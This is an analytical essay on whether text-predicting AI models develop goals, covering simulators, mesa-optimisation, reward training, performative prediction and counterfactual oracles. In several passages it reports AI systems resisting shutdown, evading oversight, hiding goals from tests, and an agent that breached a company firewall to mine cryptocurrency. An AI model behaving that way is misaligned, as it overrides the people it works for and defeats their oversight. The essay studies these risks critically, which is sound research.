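People mostly write to get something done, so a model that predicts text well has to account for what writers want. Suppose the training text includes a negotiation over a used car in which the buyer says early on that she has only £3,000, and the seller later asks for £3,500. A network that tracks the limit might give a refusal a probability of 0.9, and one that doesn't might give it 0.5. If the buyer refuses, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, so training favours weights that track the limit.

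After training, if the context contains the buyer's side of a new negotiation, the model will keep pushing for a lower price, because such a buyer would. Each message it writes adds to the evidence about what the buyer wants, so its next message pushes for a lower price too.

A widely read 2022 forum essay called models of this kind simulators and distinguished them from the characters they simulate. It compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern animals that have goals as well as rocks that don't. The same model will write lines for a seller or for a friend who talks the buyer out of the purchase, and a character can vanish when the scene changes. The essay claimed that a predictor can simulate characters with any goal and any level of competence up to its own. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the characters more effective. For example, a model that predicts chess games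 well should make a beginner's mistakes when it simulates a beginner.

The essay also considered the view that the model is an agent that cares only about predicting text. Such an agent would be expected to steer towards text that is easy to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Training by prediction doesn't encourage this behaviour, because the algorithm never has the network generate text and then scores what happens next. This argument is good as long as the training text is fixed, but forecasts that influence the events they describe need separate treatment.

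Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, turned a similar idea into a proposal for using language models safely. They compare the training data to the output of a camera. Things happen in the world, people write about some of them online, and developers collect and filter the results. To predict this data well, a model needs to represent something of the world that produced it. Representing one author at a time isn't enough, because what people write depends on their surroundings. The model then uses a prompt as evidence, inferring what sort of world would contain that text and predicting how the text would continue in that world.

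This means that a prompt can call up a dangerous character without mentioning one. Suppose a user asks for the rest of a research paper that is far better than anything people have written. The model might start with a 1 percent chance that an AI system wrote any given paper. If an AI system were 100 times as likely as a person to write one this good, the chance that an AI wrote this one would be

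(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.5.

About half the time, the model would then continue the paper as if an AI were writing it, and that imagined AI might have hostile aims. Hubinger and colleagues consider this problem potentially fatal to their approach. One of their remedies is to add details to the prompt that make a human author more likely, such as news that AI chip production has collapsed. They accept that asking for something more impressive usually means asking for something less likely, which raises the risk again. They also accept that none of their techniques would work for arbitrarily capable models.

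*Goals Without Authors*, a post by LawZero, the organisation building the Scientist AI, puts more weight on goals that persist in the network. It argues that imitating people who express goals makes a model somewhat goal-directed and gives it some bad goals. One of its examples is that people generally don't want to die and that some AI systems have resisted shutdown. The simulator account can explain the same behaviour without a lasting drive, since a model playing a character under threat will write what that character would say. A test could distinguish the two explanations, because a drive fixed in the weights should show up even when the model plays someone who is at peace with dying.

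### Training can find a network that searches

A goal could also arise without any character to imitate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

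A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. They imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches internally for doors and one that searches internally for red things would do equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network that searches for red things would competently find its way to the furniture instead of the doors.

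Why would training produce a search at all? Part of the explanation is variety. Suppose a training process has a total of *P* units of effort to spend on *N* tasks, each of which needs a different approach. It can spend effort on rules for particular tasks, or it can build a network that does *x* units of searching for itself whenever it meets a task. If building that ability costs *f*(*x*), each task gets a total of

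(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and building each unit of search uses 10 of it. Building 10 units of search then leaves 900 for rules. With 5 tasks, rules alone give each task 200 units, while the mixture gives 180 + 10 = 190. With 100 tasks, rules alone give 10 and the mixture gives 9 + 10 = 19. The mixture wins when there are many tasks because the rules have to cover all of them, while the search only has to deal with the current one. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

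Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. A program that can solve any maze, for example, may be shorter than a list of the turns through one very large maze. A system that can work out what a person would do to reach a goal can already reason about goals, and it might use that ability to choose its own outputs. Learning to imitate people could therefore also make learned optimisation more likely, and text written by billions of people is varied and full of goals.

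Hubinger and colleagues think a network is more likely to become an optimiser if it can save intermediate results, because a search takes many steps and a network without storage has to finish them all before it produces its output. Limiting memory might therefore reduce the chance that a goal forms at all, which is a separate benefit from making an existing goal harder to pursue. For language models the benefit is probably small, because a model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results in the context.

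Training may also fail to produce a search procedure, because it improves weights in small steps and performance may not improve until most of the procedure is in place. The 2019 paper offers no experiments and takes the view that the systems of its day contained no dangerous optimisers. It does suggest that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a search internally. The grandmaster-level chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has no search in its code, but its moves alone don't show whether its layers have learned to search.

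Even a language model that did search internally might have a fairly harmless objective, such as finding the most accurate prediction for the next token. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that prediction is easier to instil correctly than most objectives because it is so simple. A more worrying objective would be accuracy over the long run, which could give a system reason to influence what it later has to predict. A network can't influence a fixed collection of training text, so it could receive the same penalties under either objective. As with the red doors, training on more of the same kind of data would not resolve the ambiguity.

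### Preparing for later tokens

Search and planning both require a network to do work now for later use. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models trained only on text do this. A transformer reuses the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, so an error at a later token can change how the network learns to handle earlier ones. Wu and colleagues call it "pre-caching" when a network computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with a later one. Alternatively, the numbers most useful for the current prediction may also happen to be useful later.

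To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", blocking the training signal from later errors back to earlier calculations. A myopic network can still read the numbers it computed earlier, but training never adjusts those numbers for later use.

The first experiment used an artificial task that was very hard to do without preparation. The network received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten and add the results. A two-layer network could easily compute the function for each number as it arrived and add the results later, but would struggle to do all ten calculations at once. Ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26. So transformers can learn to prepare when the task requires it.

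Ordinary text required much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on millions of short passages.

| Training | Average penalty per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No use of earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic version kept about 94 percent of the benefit of having earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit in a model of this size. In a series of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how well they adjusted to myopic training.

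The experiment gives some support to the learned optimisation route, because it shows that training on text alone can produce a network that computes ahead. It doesn't show that any of these networks pursued a goal. They prepared for text they couldn't change. A network can also prepare its internal numbers for later tokens while still predicting each token as accurately as it can.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

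In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a clearer case of planning in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They examined how it completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and identified patterns in its activations that correspond to particular words. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

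The researchers could change the ending by intervening at that point. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". This is stronger evidence of planning than detecting information about a future word, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it.

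Holding several candidate endings and building a line towards one of them looks like a small part of what an internal search would need. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether training on text alone produced this ability. Text alone could have been enough, because human poets often choose their rhymes first and a model would predict verse better if it did the same. The plan was also limited to the model's own words in a single line of verse.

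### Selecting outputs for their effects

Training by reward can supply a goal more directly. If developers score replies by whether a customer renews a subscription, the algorithm makes any wording that leads to renewals more likely, honest or not, even if nobody in the original text wrote for that purpose. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) notes that researchers take the reward as a direct indicator of performance, whereas the penalty for next-token prediction is less closely tied to what they want from an assistant. If the reward is a poor measure of what they want, the model becomes good at pursuing the wrong goal.

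Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. If training finds the best possible policy for the two combined, the new probability of a reply *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *p*(*y*) is its original probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a reply that had a probability of 0.1 and earns one point more than every alternative. With β at 0.5, its probability rises to 0.45. With β at 0.1, it rises above 0.999.

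The formula has the same form as the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. A reward-trained model can therefore be interpreted as still predicting text, but on the assumption that the text will score well. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and consider it highly uncertain. Even if the hypothesis is true, it offers limited reassurance, because when replies score well for their effects, predicting high-scoring replies means predicting what an effective agent would write.

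Hubinger and colleagues proposed testing how easily further training could restore a reward-trained model's ability to predict ordinary text. Li, Shi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). They compared models trained only to predict text, from the Llama 2 and OLMo families, with assistants that developers had made from them. On nine collections of text, the assistants consistently predicted worse than the models they came from, even when the text was chat and instructions, which resemble the material used to train assistants. The assistants still generally did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the collection being tested.

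The poorer prediction is expected under the conditioning hypothesis, because a model that assumes it is reading a high-scoring reply should be bad at predicting a news story. The difficulty of restoring the ability is some evidence against the idea that the original predictor remains intact underneath. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't settle this, and showed only that recovery isn't trivial.

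Li and colleagues also found that the assistants' replies to a given prompt were much more alike than the text-only model's. They drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, and adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. On average, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of the assistants' replies. Long identical passages, which they call "anchor spans", often appeared in the same order, with more varied text between them. The text-only model's replies did not share an outline in this way.

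Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit plan because, they argue, an agent can't plan well if its own next steps are unpredictable. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing an incoherent token at each step, about 26 percent of 300-token replies will contain at least one, and later tokens may build on the mistake. A model can reduce this risk by keeping to passages it can reliably continue. A predictor of human text, however, has to preserve all the uncertainty about what a person might write next. Li and colleagues suggest that a model of a given size can't avoid some trade-off between acting and predicting.

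They supported this by using a simple formula to predict upcoming tokens from the internal activations of the smallest Llama 2 model and its assistant version. The predictions, which reached up to three tokens beyond the next one, were more accurate for the assistant. But the assistant's text was more predictable anyway, which may explain much of the difference. Text can be predictable without being planned, as when a shop assistant greets every customer with the same three sentences.

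The study gives limited support to the reward route. It shows that later training moves a model away from prediction and towards coherent replies, but not that the resulting model has goals about the world. Assistants of that period typically also learned from example replies, so reward alone may not account for the change. LawZero cites the study as evidence that reward training pushes a model towards "strategizing to achieve its goals", which goes well beyond what Li and colleagues measured.

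### Goals and preferences in current assistants

More recent work has tested goal-directedness directly, almost always in models that had further training after pretraining. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. They measured a model's skill at the parts of a task, predicted how well it would do at the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. A model that can measure blocks accurately but doesn't measure them all before building a tower would fall short of the prediction.

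Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. Their shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed it only moderately. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a trained model and distinct from its ability. The researchers set every goal, so the results don't show whether the models had goals of their own.

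In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had given the models. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes, then tested how well a single set of utilities explained the choices. The fit was better for larger models, which also contradicted themselves less. This is some evidence of stable preferences, but only in answers to questions. A novelist could answer the same questions consistently on behalf of a character, and the experiment didn't require the models to do anything to bring about the outcomes they chose.

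In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to a goal over time. They gave models an explicit goal in their instructions, then put them in situations that encouraged a competing one. The best performer, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer.

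That last result is what we would expect from imitation. A long record of actions that serve another goal is evidence that the character in the text has that goal, so a predictor should continue with more actions that serve it. The strong performance of the best model suggests that the drift is not severe enough to prevent long tasks, and newer models may well drift less. None of these three studies can separate the effect of text from the effect of later training. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested varying the amount of reward training, or even reversing the reward for helpfulness, and seeing how signs of agency change. That would separate the two effects much better.

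### Whether agent-like text is evidence of a goal

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use behavioural markers to tell whether a model acts as a coherent agent, but they recognised that a predictor continuing an agent's words would show the same markers. They therefore suggested comparing models with people. If a model behaves much more like an agent than people do, it probably isn't just predicting a person, although it could be predicting something more agentic. They also warned that no behavioural test can rule out that a model is hiding its goal.

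A critic in a forum discussion of the proposal thought the markers were nearly worthless. The critic argued that a model writing "I want money" is weak evidence that it wants money, because plenty of people write such things and an accurate predictor would too. If the model were secretly an agent, the critic added, its outputs would depart from accurate prediction in ways that consistently steered towards some outcome. One of the proposers replied that the markers mostly measure how agentic the predicted character is, which matters because a predicted character can have malign aims.

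The critic's test is good in principle. Suppose 30 percent of human writers who compare two accounting programs recommend the first. A predictor should recommend it about 30 percent of the time. If a model recommends it 45 percent of the time, the difference may be an ordinary error. If the model also inserts praise for the program into travel advice and recipes, where people almost never mention accounting, a goal becomes a much better explanation. Whether departures in unrelated contexts all favour the same result matters more than the size of any one departure.

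The test is hard to apply because nobody knows the true frequencies for most prompts, and reward training deliberately moves a model away from them. A goal might also affect very few outputs. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5 at one token in a million, its average penalty would rise by only about 0.000004. That change would be too small to notice in the overall score, even though the altered token might be in code that controls access to a bank.

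The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that what a model wants may not matter. In its thought experiment, someone asks a text predictor with no wants, memory or plans for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model writes this program because a helpful expert might think of it, and anyone who runs it starts an agent.

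In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders on Amazon. The essay then imagines copies of the program noticing that they are badly coordinated, adding shared records, and improving themselves until they are out of control. Each of these later steps depends on many things happening as described, and the essay gives little reason to think they all would. Its conclusion that every sufficiently capable model will end up killing people through agents goes far beyond what the story supports. The opening step is easier to accept, since scaffolds already call models repeatedly and run the code they write.

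LawZero describes a real case in which the source of an AI agent's goal was unclear. In a December 2025 preprint, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent may have been imitating people who mine cryptocurrency, or it may have learned from reward training that more resources help. The effects on the firewall and processors were the same in either case. LawZero also cites studies in which models evaded oversight, but acknowledges that such studies tend not to establish where the behaviour comes from.

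The reply about tools is convincing about immediate harm. The origin of a goal still matters to anyone trying to remove it. Deleting the context removes a character's goal, but if reward training or a learned search has put a goal in the weights, the developer has to retrain or replace the model.

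## Predictions that change what they predict

Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward a model for steering events, but published forecasts can change the events they describe. If a newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative. In one of their examples, a lender rates an applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The idea is older than machine learning. Fornasiere and colleagues note that sociologists speak of self-fulfilling prophecies and economists of reflexivity.

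Performative prediction matters to the argument from agency because it could turn accuracy into a goal about the world. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a predictor that ignores the effects of its own forecasts risks systematic errors, while one that accounts for them may have an incentive to make its forecasts come true.

### A forecast of a bank failure

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will fail this year. Depositors react, and the true probability becomes *f*(*p*). A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still accurate after people have read it. Say this bank has fixed points at 0.10 and 0.95. If the predictor publishes 0.10, most depositors stay calm and the bank has a one in ten chance of failing. If it publishes 0.95, they rush to withdraw and the bank almost certainly fails. Both forecasts are accurate,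 so requiring the predictor to be honest doesn't determine which one it should publish.

Not every fixed point is a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is accurate after publication, but the sun would have risen anyway. In a discussion of this objection in the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one commenter accepts that the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points. The bank example meets this condition.

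Now suppose that developers judge the predictor by its squared error. Let *Y* be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, so the error is (*Y* − *p*)². Writing *f* for *f*(*p*), the expected error is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = *f*(1 − *f*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term *f*(1 − *f*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, even for someone who knows the true probability *f*. The term (*f* − *p*)² measures how far the forecast *p* is from *f*. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 1.0 would make the true probability 0.96.

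| Published forecast | True probability | Uncertainty of the outcome | Inaccuracy of the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.0384 | 0.0016 | 0.04 |

The forecast that causes the run has about half the error of the one that doesn't. Publishing 1.0 gives even less error, although it implies a certainty that is wrong one time in 25. If developers tested many predictors on banks like this and kept those with the lowest error, they would tend to keep the ones that cause failures, even if nobody wanted a bank to fail.

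Selection favours certainty here, and disaster happens to be the more certain outcome. If the lower fixed point were at 0.02, its error would be 0.0196 and selection would favour the calm forecast. But developers who select for low error have no guarantee that the most predictable outcome is one people want.

Checking forecasts against outcomes would not expose the problem, since a bank with a 0.95 forecast does fail about 95 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find predictors that shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An auditor would have to ask what would have happened if the predictor had published a different forecast.

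### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

Language models usually train on a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error, but this does not remove the problem. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so an honest forecast has the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases with exactly one accurate forecast in which a different forecast scores better. It also shows that if the curve *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts that assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

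A biased coin, adapted from an example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows why. Suppose the chance of heads is

*f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5).

The only accurate forecast is 0.75, which has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 0.83 makes the true chance of heads about 0.77 and has a lower expected squared error, 0.1833. Raising the forecast slightly above 0.75 makes heads more likely, which reduces uncertainty roughly in proportion to the change. The error from the forecast's inaccuracy grows with the square of the change, so a small exaggeration lowers the total expected error.

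How much the best-scoring forecast can exaggerate depends on how strongly forecasts influence events. For squared error and two outcomes, the bound from Oesterheld and colleagues is half the slope of *f*. If raising a forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 2 points, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most 10 points. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one was 0.10. Those patterns were artificial, so this average is little evidence of how far off real forecasts would be.

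For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the exaggeration as small as desired. However, such a rule has to penalise the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model might learn to be much more careful near 2/3 than near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the exaggeration arbitrarily small. Even a rule that worked would favour some accurate forecasts over others. For example, if the forecast for a bank had fixed points at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95, the one at 0.60 would never score best.

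Another approach is to ask for forecasts that are conditional on the variable through which a forecast affects the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study such forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. For the bank, a forecaster might give one probability of failure if depositors withdraw 5 percent of their money and another if they withdraw 40 percent. Publication no longer changes the right answers, but Boeken and colleagues show that the usual scoring rules still fail to elicit them. A forecaster can gain by nudging depositors towards whichever condition makes the outcome easier to predict.

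### Past data, retraining and selection

The incentive to influence events has no effect, and so does no harm, unless the predictor is trained or selected using scores on outcomes that its forecasts influenced.

Suppose developers train a predictor on bank records from 1990 to 2020, and none of the people involved saw its forecasts. Changing a forecast then changes its score but not whether the bank failed, so the only way to lower the squared error is to make the forecast more accurate. The records may contain the effects of other people's forecasts or of an earlier model's outputs, but the predictor in training can't alter those records.

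Repeated retraining is different, because developers publish forecasts, collect the outcomes and train the next version on them. With squared error and plenty of data, each new forecast equals the frequency of failure under the last one, so

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*p*ₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model. In the coin example, a forecast that starts at 0.70 moves to 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches 0.75. Retraining can also fail to converge, as when the government rescues every bank whose forecast probability of failure is 0.5 or more and every other bank fails. No forecast is then accurate, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

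A bank with three fixed points has a tipping point. If *f* rises with *p* and the middle fixed point is at 0.60, retraining moves forecasts that start at 0.5 down to 0.10 and those that start at 0.7 up to 0.95. Retraining can therefore end with a forecast that causes runs, but this happens because of where the forecast started, not because retraining compares the two results and selects the one with the lower error.

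This is clearest in the mathematics of a training step. If *f*′ is the slope of *f*, the expected error changes with *p* at the rate

2(*p* − *f*) + *f*′(1 − 2*p*).

The first part reflects how well the forecast matches the outcome, and the second reflects how the forecast changes the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that ordinary gradient training takes each observed outcome as given, so on average it follows only the first part, which is zero at a fixed point. Standard reinforcement learning methods that treat the forecast as an action follow both parts. At the bank's upper fixed point, with a slope of 0.2, the second part is −0.18, so these reinforcement learning methods would push the forecast above 0.95. An automatic search over training settings could do the same if it selected settings by the total score of the resulting forecasts.

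| How developers train or choose the predictor | What the process rewards | Where forecasts tend to end up |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a fixed past dataset | Matching outcomes that forecasts can't change | Accurate on the past, with no pressure towards either fixed point |
| Repeated prediction on new outcomes | Matching outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced | A fixed point that depends on the start, if they settle at all |
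| Reinforcement learning or selection on realised scores | Any way of getting a good score | The best-scoring forecast, which is usually inaccurate |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have extended the convergence results for retraining to neural networks. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error once the model's influence is taken into account. This is a problem for a developer who wants low error after deployment, but it is mildly reassuring for someone worried about steering, because a process that can settle on the highest error is evidently not searching for ways to reduce error through influence.

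Once people start to read the predictor's forecasts, it will face questions with two accurate answers, and training on past data will not have determined which one it gives. The Scientist AI is meant to handle such questions by treating its own forecasts as interventions in the world.

### Hidden incentives to shift the data

Developers may move from ordinary training to selection on realised scores without noticing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the effects of this move in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive for such a shift "hidden" if a learner would not come to act on it however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would. For example, a recommendation service could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict,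 but the incentive to do so stays hidden if this effect never enters the training signal.

One test has a learner forecast two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. If the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. This false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but the learner can then reduce its error on the next round. With ordinary training, the learner passed this test by keeping its forecasts near 0.

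Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the false forecast. The error measure and the way each learner trained had not changed, but the added procedure kept the learners that were doing well, and some were doing well because they had made their own future easier to predict.

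In another test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current and previous choices. Defecting added half a point to the current reward but took a full point off the next one. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, even when it copied learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous round, so its reward is higher when the selection happens. Maximising only the current reward is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to cooperate. Even without a population, Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

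One remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's behaviour go to another. In the two tests, this brought most results close to those of ordinary training. It did not work well in a larger simulation of a news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in the topic and users who liked what they saw came back more often. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among learners with the same accuracy, it caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result shows that selection can amplify drift, but not by how much in real services.

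A company does something similar to population-based training whenever it runs several versions of a forecaster with real users and keeps the one with the lowest error. Even if each version learned only from old data, the company is choosing between them based on outcomes they influenced. A safety case based on fixed training data therefore has to cover how developers choose which model to release.

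Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents the worry about prediction machines as an informal story and relates it to oracle AI and to internal optimisers that training might produce. John_Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), raises the possibility that the machine would not recognise itself. Its model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, without linking it to the machine's own outputs.

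A capable predictor trained on past data might ignore its own influence on what it predicts unless it recognises itself. But selection can favour influence without self-recognition. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' two tests had only one or two adjustable numbers each, so they could hardly have had a concept of themselves.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

A developer who wants to train on new outcomes could try to stop the forecast from affecting the outcome that determines its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle for this purpose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. After the oracle answers a question, software decides at random whether to hide the answer.

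- Usually the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
- Occasionally it hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let *E* be an erasure, *F* the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is

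Pr(*E*) × E[ *S*(*F*, *o*) | *E* ].

Nobody reads *o* when *E* happens, so *F* can't depend on it. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects if its answer stays hidden, just as a predictor trained on past data does best by matching outcomes it can't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it. Even so, it gains nothing by giving that answer, because its reward is already fixed by the time people read the answer. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system and cares about the reward it was trained on. If training had produced a desire for accuracy over the long run, hiding answers would not remove that desire.

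The design has a cost in accuracy, because its answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast therefore made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

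after the oracle published 6. The accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not.

A prediction that changes its own outcome can be useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to become self-negating. For example, an oracle might report a 0.15 probability that a bank would fail within a year if no forecast were made. Regulators can then act to lower the risk, making that figure wrong.

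The oracle can be used for fewer questions than an ordinary predictor. Each question must be precise enough for an automatic system to score the answer, and the event must play out even when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. A hospital that would use the treatment only on the oracle's advice could never score the answer.

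Training is also slow, because the oracle is scored only on the answers that the software hides. If the software hides one answer in a hundred, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and a forecast about next year takes a year to score. Hiding half the answers would speed this up, but people then couldn't read half of them. Even if a hidden answer was a warning about a bank, the operators can't safely ask another oracle the same question. An oracle that accounted for this would predict a world in which people read the other oracle's answer, which could again influence the outcome.

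*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but the quality of the answers would depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

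## The case for a predictor without goals of its own

Like the counterfactual oracle, the Scientist AI is meant to have no incentive to influence events, but it is also meant to learn from past data and be able to predict the effects of its own answers. The fullest argument for this design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which a team led by Yoshua Bengio released in mid-2026. It covers one component, a predictor that takes a question *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). Bengio's team argue that a perfectly trained predictor would be safe behind a suitable guardrail, and that imperfect training would very rarely produce a dangerous one.

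### Keeping claims apart from facts

An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first rewrite it as true statements, a step Bengio's team call epistemic contextualization. Measurements, program outputs and proofs stay as plain statements. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes the true statement that the society's website made this claim in 2025.

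The predictor then has to explain why people said these things. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, such as that the speaker wanted to sell something, and it must always include the possibility that the claim is true. The predictor gives each explanation a probability. Suppose a herbal pill has a 10 percent chance of curing headaches, and its maker would advertise a cure with probability 0.9 if the pill worked and 0.6 if it didn't. One advertisement raises the chance that the pill works to

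(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

Ten thousand copies of an advertisement for a pill should add almost no evidence that the pill works, because the maker would copy the advertisement whether or not it did. An ordinary language model trained on those copies would become more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with flat-Earth text, from which a Scientist AI would mostly learn about the people who post it.

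A user can ask the predictor for the probability that the statement "this pill cures headaches" is true, which may be very different from what an advertiser would write. This is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals by imitation. When a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the plea is recorded as something for the predictor to explain rather than dialogue for it to continue.

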